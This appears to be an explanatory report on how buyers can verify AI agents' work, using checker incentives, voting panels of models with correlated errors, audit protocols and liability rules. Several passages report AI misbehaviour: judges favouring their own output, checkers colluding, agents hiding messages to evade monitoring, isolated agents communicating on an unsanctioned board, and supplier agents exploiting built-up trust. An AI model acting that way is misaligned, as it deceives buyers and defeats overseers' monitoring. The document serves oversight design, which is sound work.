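### The verifier's dilemma

Evidence that anyone can check is useful only if somebody checks it. Suppose a provider can save 10 dollars on a job by secretly using a worse model, but loses a 100-dollar deposit if a checker catches it. Re-running the job costs the checker 1 dollar, and catching a cheat earns the checker 20 dollars from the deposit.

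If a share q of the jobs is dishonest, the checker earns 20q − 1 dollars per check. Checking loses money when fewer than 5% of jobs are dishonest. This creates the verifier's dilemma, in which checkers earn less as the market becomes more honest, so they stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

If checkers examine a share r of the jobs, cheating pays for the provider as long as 10(1 − r) > 100r, or r is below about 9.1%. The market therefore tends towards a state in which about 5% of jobs are dishonest and checkers examine about 9% of all jobs. Doubling the deposit to 200 dollars would reduce the share of jobs that need checking to 4.8% but leave cheating at 5%, because the cheating rate depends on what checkers earn and spend. Raising the checkers' reward to 50 dollars would lower the cheating rate to 2%. But the reward has to stay well below the deposit, or a cheating provider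 could report itself under another name and get most of its money back.

The simplest remedy is for the buyer to pay for random checks. Re-running 10% of jobs costs an average of 10 cents per job and makes cheating unprofitable, as long as the provider can't predict which jobs the buyer will choose. But a paid checker may approve everything without looking. A market can test its checkers by planting wrong results. If 6% of the results are planted errors and a checker earns 20 dollars for each one it finds, it makes 1.20 dollars per job on average even when nobody cheats. The market pays for this and must keep the planted errors secret. To stop checkers from copying each other, it can also make each one submit a hash of its own result before seeing anyone else's.

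Bonds for checkers don't solve the problem on their own. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, consider a cheat who bribes evaluators, the parties that approve work for payment. If the cheat needs t approvals and each evaluator has a probability q of losing its bond for a false one, the bond b deters the bribe when

b > g/(tq).

If cheating would gain 5,000 dollars and requires three false approvals, each approver's bond must exceed 3,333 dollars when half of false approvals lead to a penalty, and 33,333 dollars when only one in twenty does. Cryptographic proofs avoid most of the dilemma, because a buyer can check one in under a minute for almost nothing.

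### Is ERC-8004's validation registry in use?

ERC-8004's designers planned a registry for such checks. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), a requester names an agent and a validator and can link to the test, and the validator then records a score from 0 to 100. Marlin, which makes tools for secure hardware, explains that the request includes a hash that commits to the task's inputs and outputs, and that the check takes place outside the blockchain. The validator can put up a stake and re-run the work, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on secure hardware.

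The validation registry has no confirmed use on a main network. Xiong and colleagues found none up to 13 May 2026. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry as running only on test networks while its developers finished the procedure for hardware attestation. 0G Labs (2026) reported in July that it had installed the production versions of the identity and reputation registries on its own blockchain, but it didn't list the validation registry. The standard was still a draft.

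Even a working registry wouldn't guarantee evidence that anyone can recheck. A score of 95 without supporting evidence is just an opinion, and the requester may have picked a friend as the validator. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, warns that relying on one validator creates a single point of trust, and proposes networks of independent validators. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* notes that a blockchain cannot itself determine whether a model reasoned correctly or retrieved true information. When Sun and colleagues tested eight records on a local copy of the existing registries, the software accepted all of them, although seven had missing or contradictory links to the work or the payment.

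Sun and colleagues also tested making payment depend on a check, using the ERC-8183 escrow contract for tasks in which an agent had to compute the hash of a document.

| Who decides | Wrong results paid | Correct results paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator of the client's choice | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that checks the hash, started by the evaluator | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

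They constructed these cases, so the counts show what each arrangement permits, not how often evaluators cheat. In the second row, the evaluator could no longer approve bad work, but it could still keep an honest provider from being paid by never running the check.

### The Combined Evidence Protocol

The same approach can apply to decisions about who may enter a market. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, already runs software that compares a proposed action with the agent's permissions and signs the verdict, which anyone can recompute. Kroehl's plan for checking marketplaces' admission rules uses the Combined Evidence Protocol, which has five conditions that must all hold at once, to determine when enough independent organisations have joined for such evidence to count across the network.

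| Condition | Test network | Target for the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period without a valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Qualified relying parties | At least 11 | At least 101 |
| Independent clusters of relying parties | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Cap on one party's share of the voting weight | 10% | 10% |
| Cap on one cluster's share | 34% or more | 33% |

An attacker could meet the second condition by inventing 101 companies. To meet all five, the attacker would also have to get them past the registry's filter against Sybil attacks, spread them across four clusters, keep each below the caps, and avoid a veto for a month.

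To verify the result, an outsider would

1. read the Merkle root and the address of the data from a blockchain, download the data and confirm that it matches the root;
2. remove relying parties that are inactive, have too low a trust score or fail the Sybil filter;
3. group the others into clusters according to who endorses them;
4. test the five conditions.

Because the data and formula are public, anyone can run the calculation and expose a false count, so no one needs to appoint a trusted measurer. But somebody still has to record the data, and the Merkle root doesn't show that the list was complete or true to begin with. The trust scores and the Sybil filter also come from the registry. The five conditions don't test any admission decision. A marketplace could meet all five and still wrongly exclude a supplier, and only the verdict on that supplier would reveal the mistake. A single qualified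 party could also block the result, because any valid veto makes the first condition fail.

The clusters may be easy to evade. Kroehl puts two parties in the same cluster if their endorsers overlap by more than 80%. Overlap is usually defined as the number of shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers. On that definition, two parties with ten endorsers each and nine in common overlap by 9/11, or 82%. With eight in common, they overlap by 8/12, or 67%, and count as independent. The owner of a group of fake companies would therefore need only two separate endorsers for each. The registry makes this harder by also penalising agents with endorsements from fewer than three lines of business, but nobody has tested these defences against a serious attack.

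The protocol is at an early stage, and the account of it comes from the company that operates the registry. In June 2026 the registry held only dozens of agents and endorsements. MolTrust had fixed the thresholds, and the calculation could run on a test network, but the company had not yet built the register of relying parties or anchored the data on several blockchains. In the first phase, only verifiers who sign a data-protection contract may recompute the result. Kroehl plans to remove this requirement later by using zero-knowledge proofs.

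### Work that nobody can cheaply repeat

All these methods work best when a task has a definite answer that depends only on its inputs. But if the manufacturer asks an agent for a legal opinion on whether a supply contract protects it against late delivery, a second run may give a different answer, and two good lawyers might also disagree. Mittal concedes that when a capability is hard to reproduce, a notary's statement is again little more than an authority's word. Sun and colleagues similarly point out that for subjective work, there may be no evidence that could prove an evaluator wrong, so the evaluator's bond would never be at risk.

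Some actions also can't be repeated because the first attempt changes the situation. An agent that negotiates a discount can't hold the same negotiation twice, because the supplier already knows its first offer. Repeating an order for sensors would buy a second batch. A checker can verify the signed offers and the receipt, but can't find out whether a better negotiator would have got a lower price.

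Parts of such work may still be checkable. The manufacturer can confirm that every clause the legal agent quotes appears in the contract and that the dates and penalties are correct. Partial checks can help considerably when several agents work in sequence. If each of three agents is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the final result is right 61% of the time. A check after each step that catches and corrects half of the errors raises this to 79%. Whether the clause would hold up in court is still a matter of judgement, so the manufacturer needs a second opinion on that from a lawyer or other AI models.

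## Votes among AI checkers that may share the same errors

A lawyer may charge hundreds of dollars for a second opinion, while an AI model can give one for a few cents. A manufacturer could therefore ask five models whether its supply contract guarantees compensation for late delivery, and accept the answer that at least three of them give.

The case for such a vote dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published the argument now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that all voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and adding voters brings its accuracy ever closer to 100%. If five checkers are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

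10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.

A majority of nine checkers would be right 98% of the time. But if the contract is so unusual that each checker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

The gain also disappears wherever the checkers share a judgement. Suppose this happens in half of all cases, perhaps because all five models learned the same mistaken legal rule from the same websites. In those cases five votes give no more information than one, and the majority is right 80% of the time. In the other half it is right 94% of the time, for an overall rate of 87%. Extra checkers improve only the independent half, so even with a thousand checkers the majority would be right at most 90% of the time (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100%).

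### Seven copies of one model

Engineers have long used voting to keep a computer system running when some of its machines fail or send false data. Their method, Byzantine fault tolerance, takes its name from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. To tolerate f faulty members, a group needs n members, where

n ≥ 3f + 1.

In a group of n members, up to f may be faulty and never answer, so the group has to decide once it has n − f answers. But the missing members may be honest ones with slow connections, and then all f faulty members are among those that answered. The n − 2f honest answers outnumber the f faulty ones only if n is greater than 3f. A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

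The formula doesn't give the probability that faults stay within that limit. Suppose seven AI checkers each approve a bad answer 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more err together in only about 0.4% of cases. If all seven are copies of one model and receive the same text, a mistake by one is likely to appear in all of them, and the group fails in close to 5% of cases, even if seven different companies run the copies. An attacker may also need only one misleading passage to fool them all.

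Mittal makes much the same objection. AI agents typically fail by giving a fluent wrong answer, with no intent to deceive. Agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a two-thirds majority can be wrong together. Sorting members into honest and faulty also discards the probability that a given answer is correct, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

### How often different models make the same mistake

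The manufacturer could choose five different models instead of five copies of one, but different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where two models were both wrong. With three wrong options, two models choosing at random would give the same wrong answer a third of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the actual rate was 60% on some benchmarks. Two closely related models from Meta matched 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

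*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported an even higher rate for legal questions, which are closer to the manufacturer's contract. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one. A much smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), used 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six wrong, and the errors that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model tended to be confident ones.

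Kohli tested the jury theorem with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72%.

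| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (main test) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | not reported |

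Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the main test φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges the panel added, it could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

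Some of these errors are debatable, because the human annotators were often divided. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Comparing the vote with the best single model is somewhat unfair to voting, since nobody can tell which model is best without knowing the right answers. The average judge in the main test was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote beat a judge picked at random. When the panel was split, its majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when all nine judges agreed, so a buyer has good reason to look more closely at a split vote. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases instead of once in 11.

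### Judges that prefer their own work

An agent may run on the same model as one of the judges checking its work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models prefer their own output when they act as judges. That would give a supplier a reason to use whatever model the buyer uses for checking.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B judge their own and each other's reasoning on 200 questions. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek-R1-1.5B approved its own 11 points less often than GPT-OSS-20B's. Huang and colleagues interpret this as favouritism in one model and self-criticism in the other. But GPT-OSS-20B is much larger, and both judges may have preferred its reasoning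 because it was better. Approval rates from a judge that had written neither set of reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

Judges can also share a bias unrelated to who wrote the work. When Kohli's nine models chose the better of two answers, all nine favoured the one labelled A, even though their instructions warned against this. A supplier that got its offer listed first could therefore gain an advantage with every judge. The buyer can counter this bias cheaply by asking each judge again with the order reversed.

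### An experiment on trust between agents

Checkers may also miss the same error because they have all stopped checking. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied when AI agents check each other's work and when they trust it without checking.

In Chen's game, four agents must find a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents endorse an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents who escape keep their remaining coins.

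Agents A, B and C ran on the same model. The fourth agent, D, followed a script that determined when its answer would be wrong. Chen compared how often the models checked with and without memory of earlier games, and treated the reduction with memory as a measure of trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after that failure |
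|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models checked a reliable team about 60% to 85% less. GPT-5.4-mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. After agent D's early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. When D failed twice after three reliable games, Opus almost doubled its checks, from 1.3 to 2.5 per game.

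The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in two consecutive games, Sonnet later aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. A supplier that spaces out its failures might attract less suspicion than one whose failures come close together.

Excess checking lowered both earnings and survival in this game. With a reliable D, Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 0.9 coins per agent per game, while GPT-5.1 earned 3.8. In the games where D sometimes failed, 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Wrong passwords killed less than 1% of Flash's agents and about 5% of GPT-5.1's, but about 56% of Flash's agents died because nobody volunteered, compared with 11% of GPT-5.1's.

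These losses depend on Chen's rules, under which delay leads to death. A manufacturer that waits a day for another check usually loses much less. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. The drop in checking matters more to a buyer, because a dishonest supplier can build up trust and then exploit it, as on a rating platform. If all the buyer's checkers run on one model, they may all start to check less at the same time. Setting a minimum rate of checks would be safer than letting the checkers decide.

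### TRUST: dividing an argument among auditors

In *TRUST* (April 2026), Huang, Tan and colleagues presented an expanded version of their system for auditing an AI model's reasoning without a central judge. The system examines the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes down to reach its answer, because a model can get the right answer by luck. In their medical example, a model confuses a patient's age with other values and skips a rule, but still gets the correct risk score.

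Suppose a model has explained why a sensor meets the manufacturer's specification. Software that uses a language model splits the explanation into parts at five levels.

| Level | Example | Usual auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether the sensor meets the specification | AI model or human expert |
| Strategy | Compare its operating range with the required range | AI model or human expert |
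| Tactic | Convert both ranges to Celsius | AI model or human expert |
| Step | Conclude that the sensor works at the lowest required temperature | AI model, or a human if the step is hard |
| Operation | Convert 14 °F to −10 °C | Ordinary program |

For each part, the system draws a committee at random from auditors who have put down a stake. The auditors see only that part and what it directly depends on, and they submit a hash of their vote before anyone reveals a vote. A part passes if the auditors who approve it hold at least 66% of the committee's stake. The system then combines the results into a verdict on the whole trace, which fails if any part on the main line from goal to answer has failed.

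A larger stake makes an auditor more likely to be drawn and gives its vote more weight, so doubling a small stake roughly quadruples the auditor's expected influence. This rule greatly favors wealthy auditors, though creating fake identities brings no advantage.

Huang and colleagues tested TRUST in 2025 on 200 reasoning traces with known errors, using small models as auditors. They simulated dishonest auditors by flipping a share of the votes.

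| Method | No votes flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 72.4% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| Simple majority of AI models | 68.7% | 64.9% | 61.4% |
| Best single AI model | 67.7% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

TRUST did best throughout. Huang and colleagues write that its lead over a simple majority widened as more votes were flipped, but by their own figures it shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0. Flipped votes are also a mild form of dishonesty, because real cheats would concentrate on the few parts that decide whether a bad trace passes. In the separate test for favouritism, TRUST was right only 34% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

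The mathematical guarantee is supposed to hold with up to 30% dishonest human auditors, but it assumes that AI auditors never cheat, err only 5% of the time, and err independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may be correlated and suggest using different model families. Their example of five human auditors, of whom at least four must vote correctly, also seems to contain a mistake. They assume that 10% of the auditors are malicious and that honest ones err 30% of the time, so each vote is correct with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. They put the chance of at least four correct votes at 84.7%, but their formula gives 39%.

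The payments could make shared errors worse. TRUST treats a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. In one example, an auditor earns 6 for agreeing and has up to a 50% chance of losing 8 for disagreeing. An auditor who notices an error that all the others missed could therefore lose up to 4 on average by reporting it, or earn 6 by keeping quiet. TRUST also plants errors with known answers and can reward a lone correct vote, but only on the planted parts.

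### Agreements between checkers

Hashed votes stop a checker from copying the others, but not from agreeing on a verdict with them beforehand. The checkers might have the same owner or take the same bribe, or two agents might approve each other's work because both benefit. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking communication. Isolating agents can also fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

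Collusion can look exactly like a shared error from outside, because both produce identical wrong votes. A buyer needs protection from both, but the difference matters for penalties. A rule that takes the deposits of everyone who approved a false result would also punish honest checkers that shared an error, but exempting shared errors would give colluders an easy excuse.

### Choosing and supervising the checkers

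Using models from different families has done little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel was worth.

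Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering the error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

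Their measurements on 15 open-weight models from five families fit this pattern. They used two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer should therefore look for accurate checkers before considering which companies made them.

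Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no known answers. The buyer asks each checker to judge two opposite claims separately, such as "the sensor works at −40 °C" and "the sensor fails at −40 °C". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' text answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both checkers had accepted, depending on the set-up. The test can't expose a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

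People and ordinary programs are less likely than another language model to repeat a language model's mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli draws labels at random for each question, so the estimate would miss any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Human checks are slow, and Huang and colleagues expect them to cost $1 to $10 each.

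Suppose a panel of AI models is right 80% of the time and a human reviewer is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If both must approve, bad work passes 6% of the time instead of 20%. But good work passes only 56% of the time, so the manufacturer would need a way to settle many false alarms. A program that compares an extracted temperature with the original data sheet costs less than a cent and produces few false alarms.

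Random, hidden assignment works better against bribery than against shared errors. If 20% of equally weighted auditors take bribes and a committee of five needs four approvals, a random draw gives the briber enough votes only 0.7% of the time. A briber who can find out who is on the committee can offer bribes to those five. TRUST's public ledger records which auditors receive which parts, so the ledger should keep their names secret until they have voted. Hiding the author's name from the judges may also reduce favouritism, unless a model can recognise its own style.

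Random audits are the best way to find out how reliable a panel's agreement is. The manufacturer would pick some unanimous approvals at random and check them by a method the panel doesn't use, such as a laboratory test. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's main test, 30 audits would have a 94% chance of exposing at least one error. Auditing only split votes would miss all of these errors. Auditing the sensor's temperature range costs little, but each audit of the contract requires a lawyer.

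## Who answers when trust was misplaced

Audits can show the manufacturer how often its checkers are wrong, but they don't recover money already lost. Suppose the purchasing agent pays 5,000 dollars for the sensors, the supplier agent confirms the order, and nothing arrives. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, so the manufacturer can't blame its purchasing agent. Whether anyone else has to answer for the loss depends on what that agent relied on.

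### The missing sensors under five arrangements

| What the agent relied on | Who can be identified | Evidence that survives | Who judges | Sanction | Appeal for a wrongly excluded supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The domain's holder, or a company if the CA checked company records | The certificate and its log entry, but not the order | A court | Revocation at most | Apply to another CA |
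| Platform score | The account holder, whose details the operator knows | Messages, payments and ratings, all held by the operator | The operator | Suspension, and a refund if the operator still holds the money | To the operator, and for larger platforms in the EU also to an outside body |
| Administrator's approval | The manager who admitted the purchasing agent | The manufacturer's own logs | The manufacturer | Less access for its own agent | To the same administrator |
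| Peer endorsements | The endorsers' keys, and sometimes their names | Signed endorsements | Each reader separately | Less weight for those endorsers | Persuade each peer in turn |
| Repeatable check | Nobody, unless the checker also asks for names | Inputs, method and result | Anyone who repeats the check, or a program | A refund or lost deposit, if agreed in advance | Repeat the check |

A certificate is weaker evidence of a purchase than it looks. The supplier's server signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, but both sides protect later messages with secret keys that they share. The manufacturer could therefore have written the supplier's confirmation itself, so a saved copy of the conversation doesn't prove that the supplier confirmed the order. To convince a court, the manufacturer would want an order confirmation that the supplier's agent had signed separately.

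Non-delivery is hard to prove too, because the manufacturer has to show that something didn't happen. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by putting the money in escrow with a program that pays the supplier only after receiving a delivery record signed by the carrier. But the program doesn't check what was shipped, so it would also pay a supplier that sent worthless goods.

An honest supplier can suffer from a mistake in any of these arrangements. If a platform wrongly suspends it, it loses all its sales there at once, but a single decision can restore them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires every platform to give reasons for a suspension. All but small platforms must also handle complaints without leaving the decision entirely to software, and the supplier can take a dispute with them to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding. Among peers, no single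 mistake can exclude the supplier completely, but if forty companies have each put it on a private blocklist, it must appeal to each one separately. A verdict that anyone can recompute, which Kroehl wants to combine with the Combined Evidence Protocol, would help the supplier prove the mistake, but somebody would still need the power to correct it.

### Ten endorsers and nobody to sue

Critics object that peer verification spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. Suppose ten companies endorsed the sensor supplier. One had checked its company registration, another had tested a sample, and a third had bought something from it two years ago. Each can truthfully say that its own statement was correct. Even if all ten accepted an equal share of the blame, each would owe 500 dollars, which is probably too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

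*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that when agents pass work down a chain, each may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, like a router that forwards whatever it receives. A small misunderstanding at the start can then reach the end of the chain without anyone questioning it.

Missing records make it harder to establish who is responsible. Reid and colleagues describe a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation logs its own agents' actions but nobody can combine the logs. They recommend a shared way to identify agents, a common log that nobody can secretly alter, and a signature from each participant on its own part of the record. The signature commits the participant to that version of events, which makes it harder to change its account later, but it doesn't prove that an action took place.

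Defenders of peer verification have three replies to the objection. The first is that signed attestations can make each party responsible for the next. If the supplier hires a warehouse agent to ship the sensors, the purchasing agent has no contract with the warehouse and may not know that it exists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the supplier monitor the warehouse and send the buyer a signed report on its work. The buyer then holds the supplier responsible for supervising the warehouse. But the buyer has to trust the supplier's ability to supervise, and the paper suggests having a trusted third party certify that ability, so the buyer would again rely on an authority.

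An attestation such as "We have traded with this supplier" commits the signer to very little. It would be more useful if it also stated what the signer will pay, for example "We will pay up to 500 dollars if an order placed before June doesn't arrive within 30 days." Ten such guarantees would cover the manufacturer's loss.

Endorsers can also put down deposits so that there is money to back their guarantees. Each deposit has to be reserved for a particular order, since otherwise all the customers a supplier cheats must share the same money. If the ten endorsers deposit 500 dollars each and the supplier then cheats 20 customers out of 5,000 dollars apiece, the deposits cover only 250 dollars of each customer's loss.

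The remaining reply is to tie each agent to its principal with a credential, so that a buyer can tell whether ten endorsing agents have the same principal. A reputation system could then count all endorsements from one principal's agents as a single endorsement. This could make a large difference. Reid and colleagues mention that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or one for every 88 agents. Principals could still evade this limit by hiring other people to register agents for them.

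The three replies answer the objection reasonably well for parties that have agreed to them in advance, but not on an open registry, where endorsers are identified only by account numbers and have made no commitments.

### Named authorities that owe little

Authorities attract the opposite complaint. The manufacturer knows exactly which company to write to, but that company has usually limited what it owes.

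Under the CA/Browser Forum's baseline requirements, a CA that issued a certificate correctly may disclaim liability for losses beyond those it accepts in its published policy. In the sensor case, the CA made no mistake, because the supplier did control orders.example.com. The manufacturer would therefore normally get nothing from the CA. Even a CA that broke the rules may limit its liability if it publishes the limit.

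The CA/Browser Forum sets a minimum liability for certificate authorities (CAs) only on extended validation certificates, which involve the most thorough checks of a company's identity. A CA may not limit its liability for these certificates to less than 2,000 dollars per relying party and certificate, and the relying party must prove its claim. Browser makers get better protection than their users, because the forum requires CAs to indemnify browser makers against claims over certificates. In its subscriber agreement, Let's Encrypt accepts no liability for any loss connected with its certificates.

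Platforms also cap their liability. Upwork's user agreement has capped the company's liability to a user at 2,500 dollars or the fees it kept from that user's contracts in the previous six months, whichever is less. If a platform with such a cap kept 10% of the 5,000-dollar order and the manufacturer had bought nothing else, it could owe the manufacturer at most 500 dollars. If the platform still held the payment in escrow and returned all of it, the manufacturer would get back the full 5,000 dollars.

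These limits help keep certificates affordable, so they are not simply a way to dodge responsibility. A CA that earned 50 dollars per certificate and covered losses of 5,000 dollars would spend all its revenue on compensation if one customer in a hundred turned out to be a fraud. It would have to raise its prices or investigate customers much more closely, and small suppliers might then go without certificates. But the limits weaken the argument that authorities are more accountable because they have names. A name helps the manufacturer find the supplier and sue it. To get its money back without a lawsuit, the manufacturer needs money set aside beforehand in escrow, as a deposit or through insurance, and both kinds of trust can provide that.

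### One organisation, a federation and the open internet

The available remedies also depend on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which differ in the minimum set of rules that any two agents share.

In the simplest setting, one organisation runs all the agents. Trust can rest on provenance, because the organisation knows where each agent came from and how it is configured. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders from an agent in its own warehouse and the sensors disappear, the manufacturer has no other party to sue, but it doesn't need one because it holds all the logs and can correct both agents.

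In a federation, several organisations accept common rules, which are set by the members themselves or by a marketplace. Trust depends on those rules and on whoever enforces them. Reid and colleagues recommend that members agree on the meaning of words such as "delivery", test their agents together, and decide in advance how to resolve disputes. Otherwise each side can insist that its own agent behaved correctly.

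In one example, nobody cheats. A company authorises its agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware when it meant to authorise 10,000. The company corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. A seller with a perfect reputation and a large deposit would have made the same deal. The buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the agent's authority again just before the purchase would have prevented the problem, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

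On the open internet, agents have no common rules and nobody vouches for strangers. Reid and colleagues conclude that trust exists there only where it has been verified. They advise companies to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, because an attacker can easily fake good behaviour for a while. Each company should decide for itself which strangers its agents may deal with, after what checks and for how much money.

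An agent can move from a federation to the open internet without its owner noticing. The supplier agent might offer a 5% discount if the purchasing agent completes the order at another address. By accepting, the purchasing agent would save 250 dollars but lose the marketplace's escrow and dispute process. The manufacturer can prevent this by limiting its agent to a fixed list of services.

### Why agents have no public identity system

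Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent identity are mature, including those for identifiers that don't depend on a central registry and credentials that anyone can verify. But they find no issuer that enough people trust. They compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, which made certificates free and automatic.

Reid and colleagues give several reasons why no such issuer has appeared. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for agents it doesn't control. People who run agents on their own computers have no obvious issuer, and nobody can force them to use one. Companies may also implement the standards differently, so one company's credentials don't work with another's software. No single party has both the standing to bring everyone together and a way to pay for the service. They think a standards body with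 government funding might be best placed to do this, but none has taken it on.

Revoking a credential is also difficult without a central service that stays in contact with everyone who might check it, because the issuer can't reliably tell them all that it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

The Agent Name Service could fill part of this gap, but it identifies a domain, not a person. The comparison with Let's Encrypt may also be too optimistic, because software can check control of a domain in seconds, while checking who is legally responsible for an agent takes documents and often a human to examine them. An automatic issuer for agents would make it easy to recognise an agent seen before, but the manufacturer might still not know whom to sue.

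### Limits that loosen as evidence accumulates

A company dealing with an unknown or unfamiliar supplier can start with small orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "graduated authority", in which an agent with little evidence behind it faces strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction and mandatory human oversight. As its reputation grows, it can work with less supervision.

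The limits also depend on the task. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent could hold standing permissions based on, for example, its safety certification or a reputation score above some threshold. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, with a human's approval where appropriate. An agent that hands part of the work to another agent may pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

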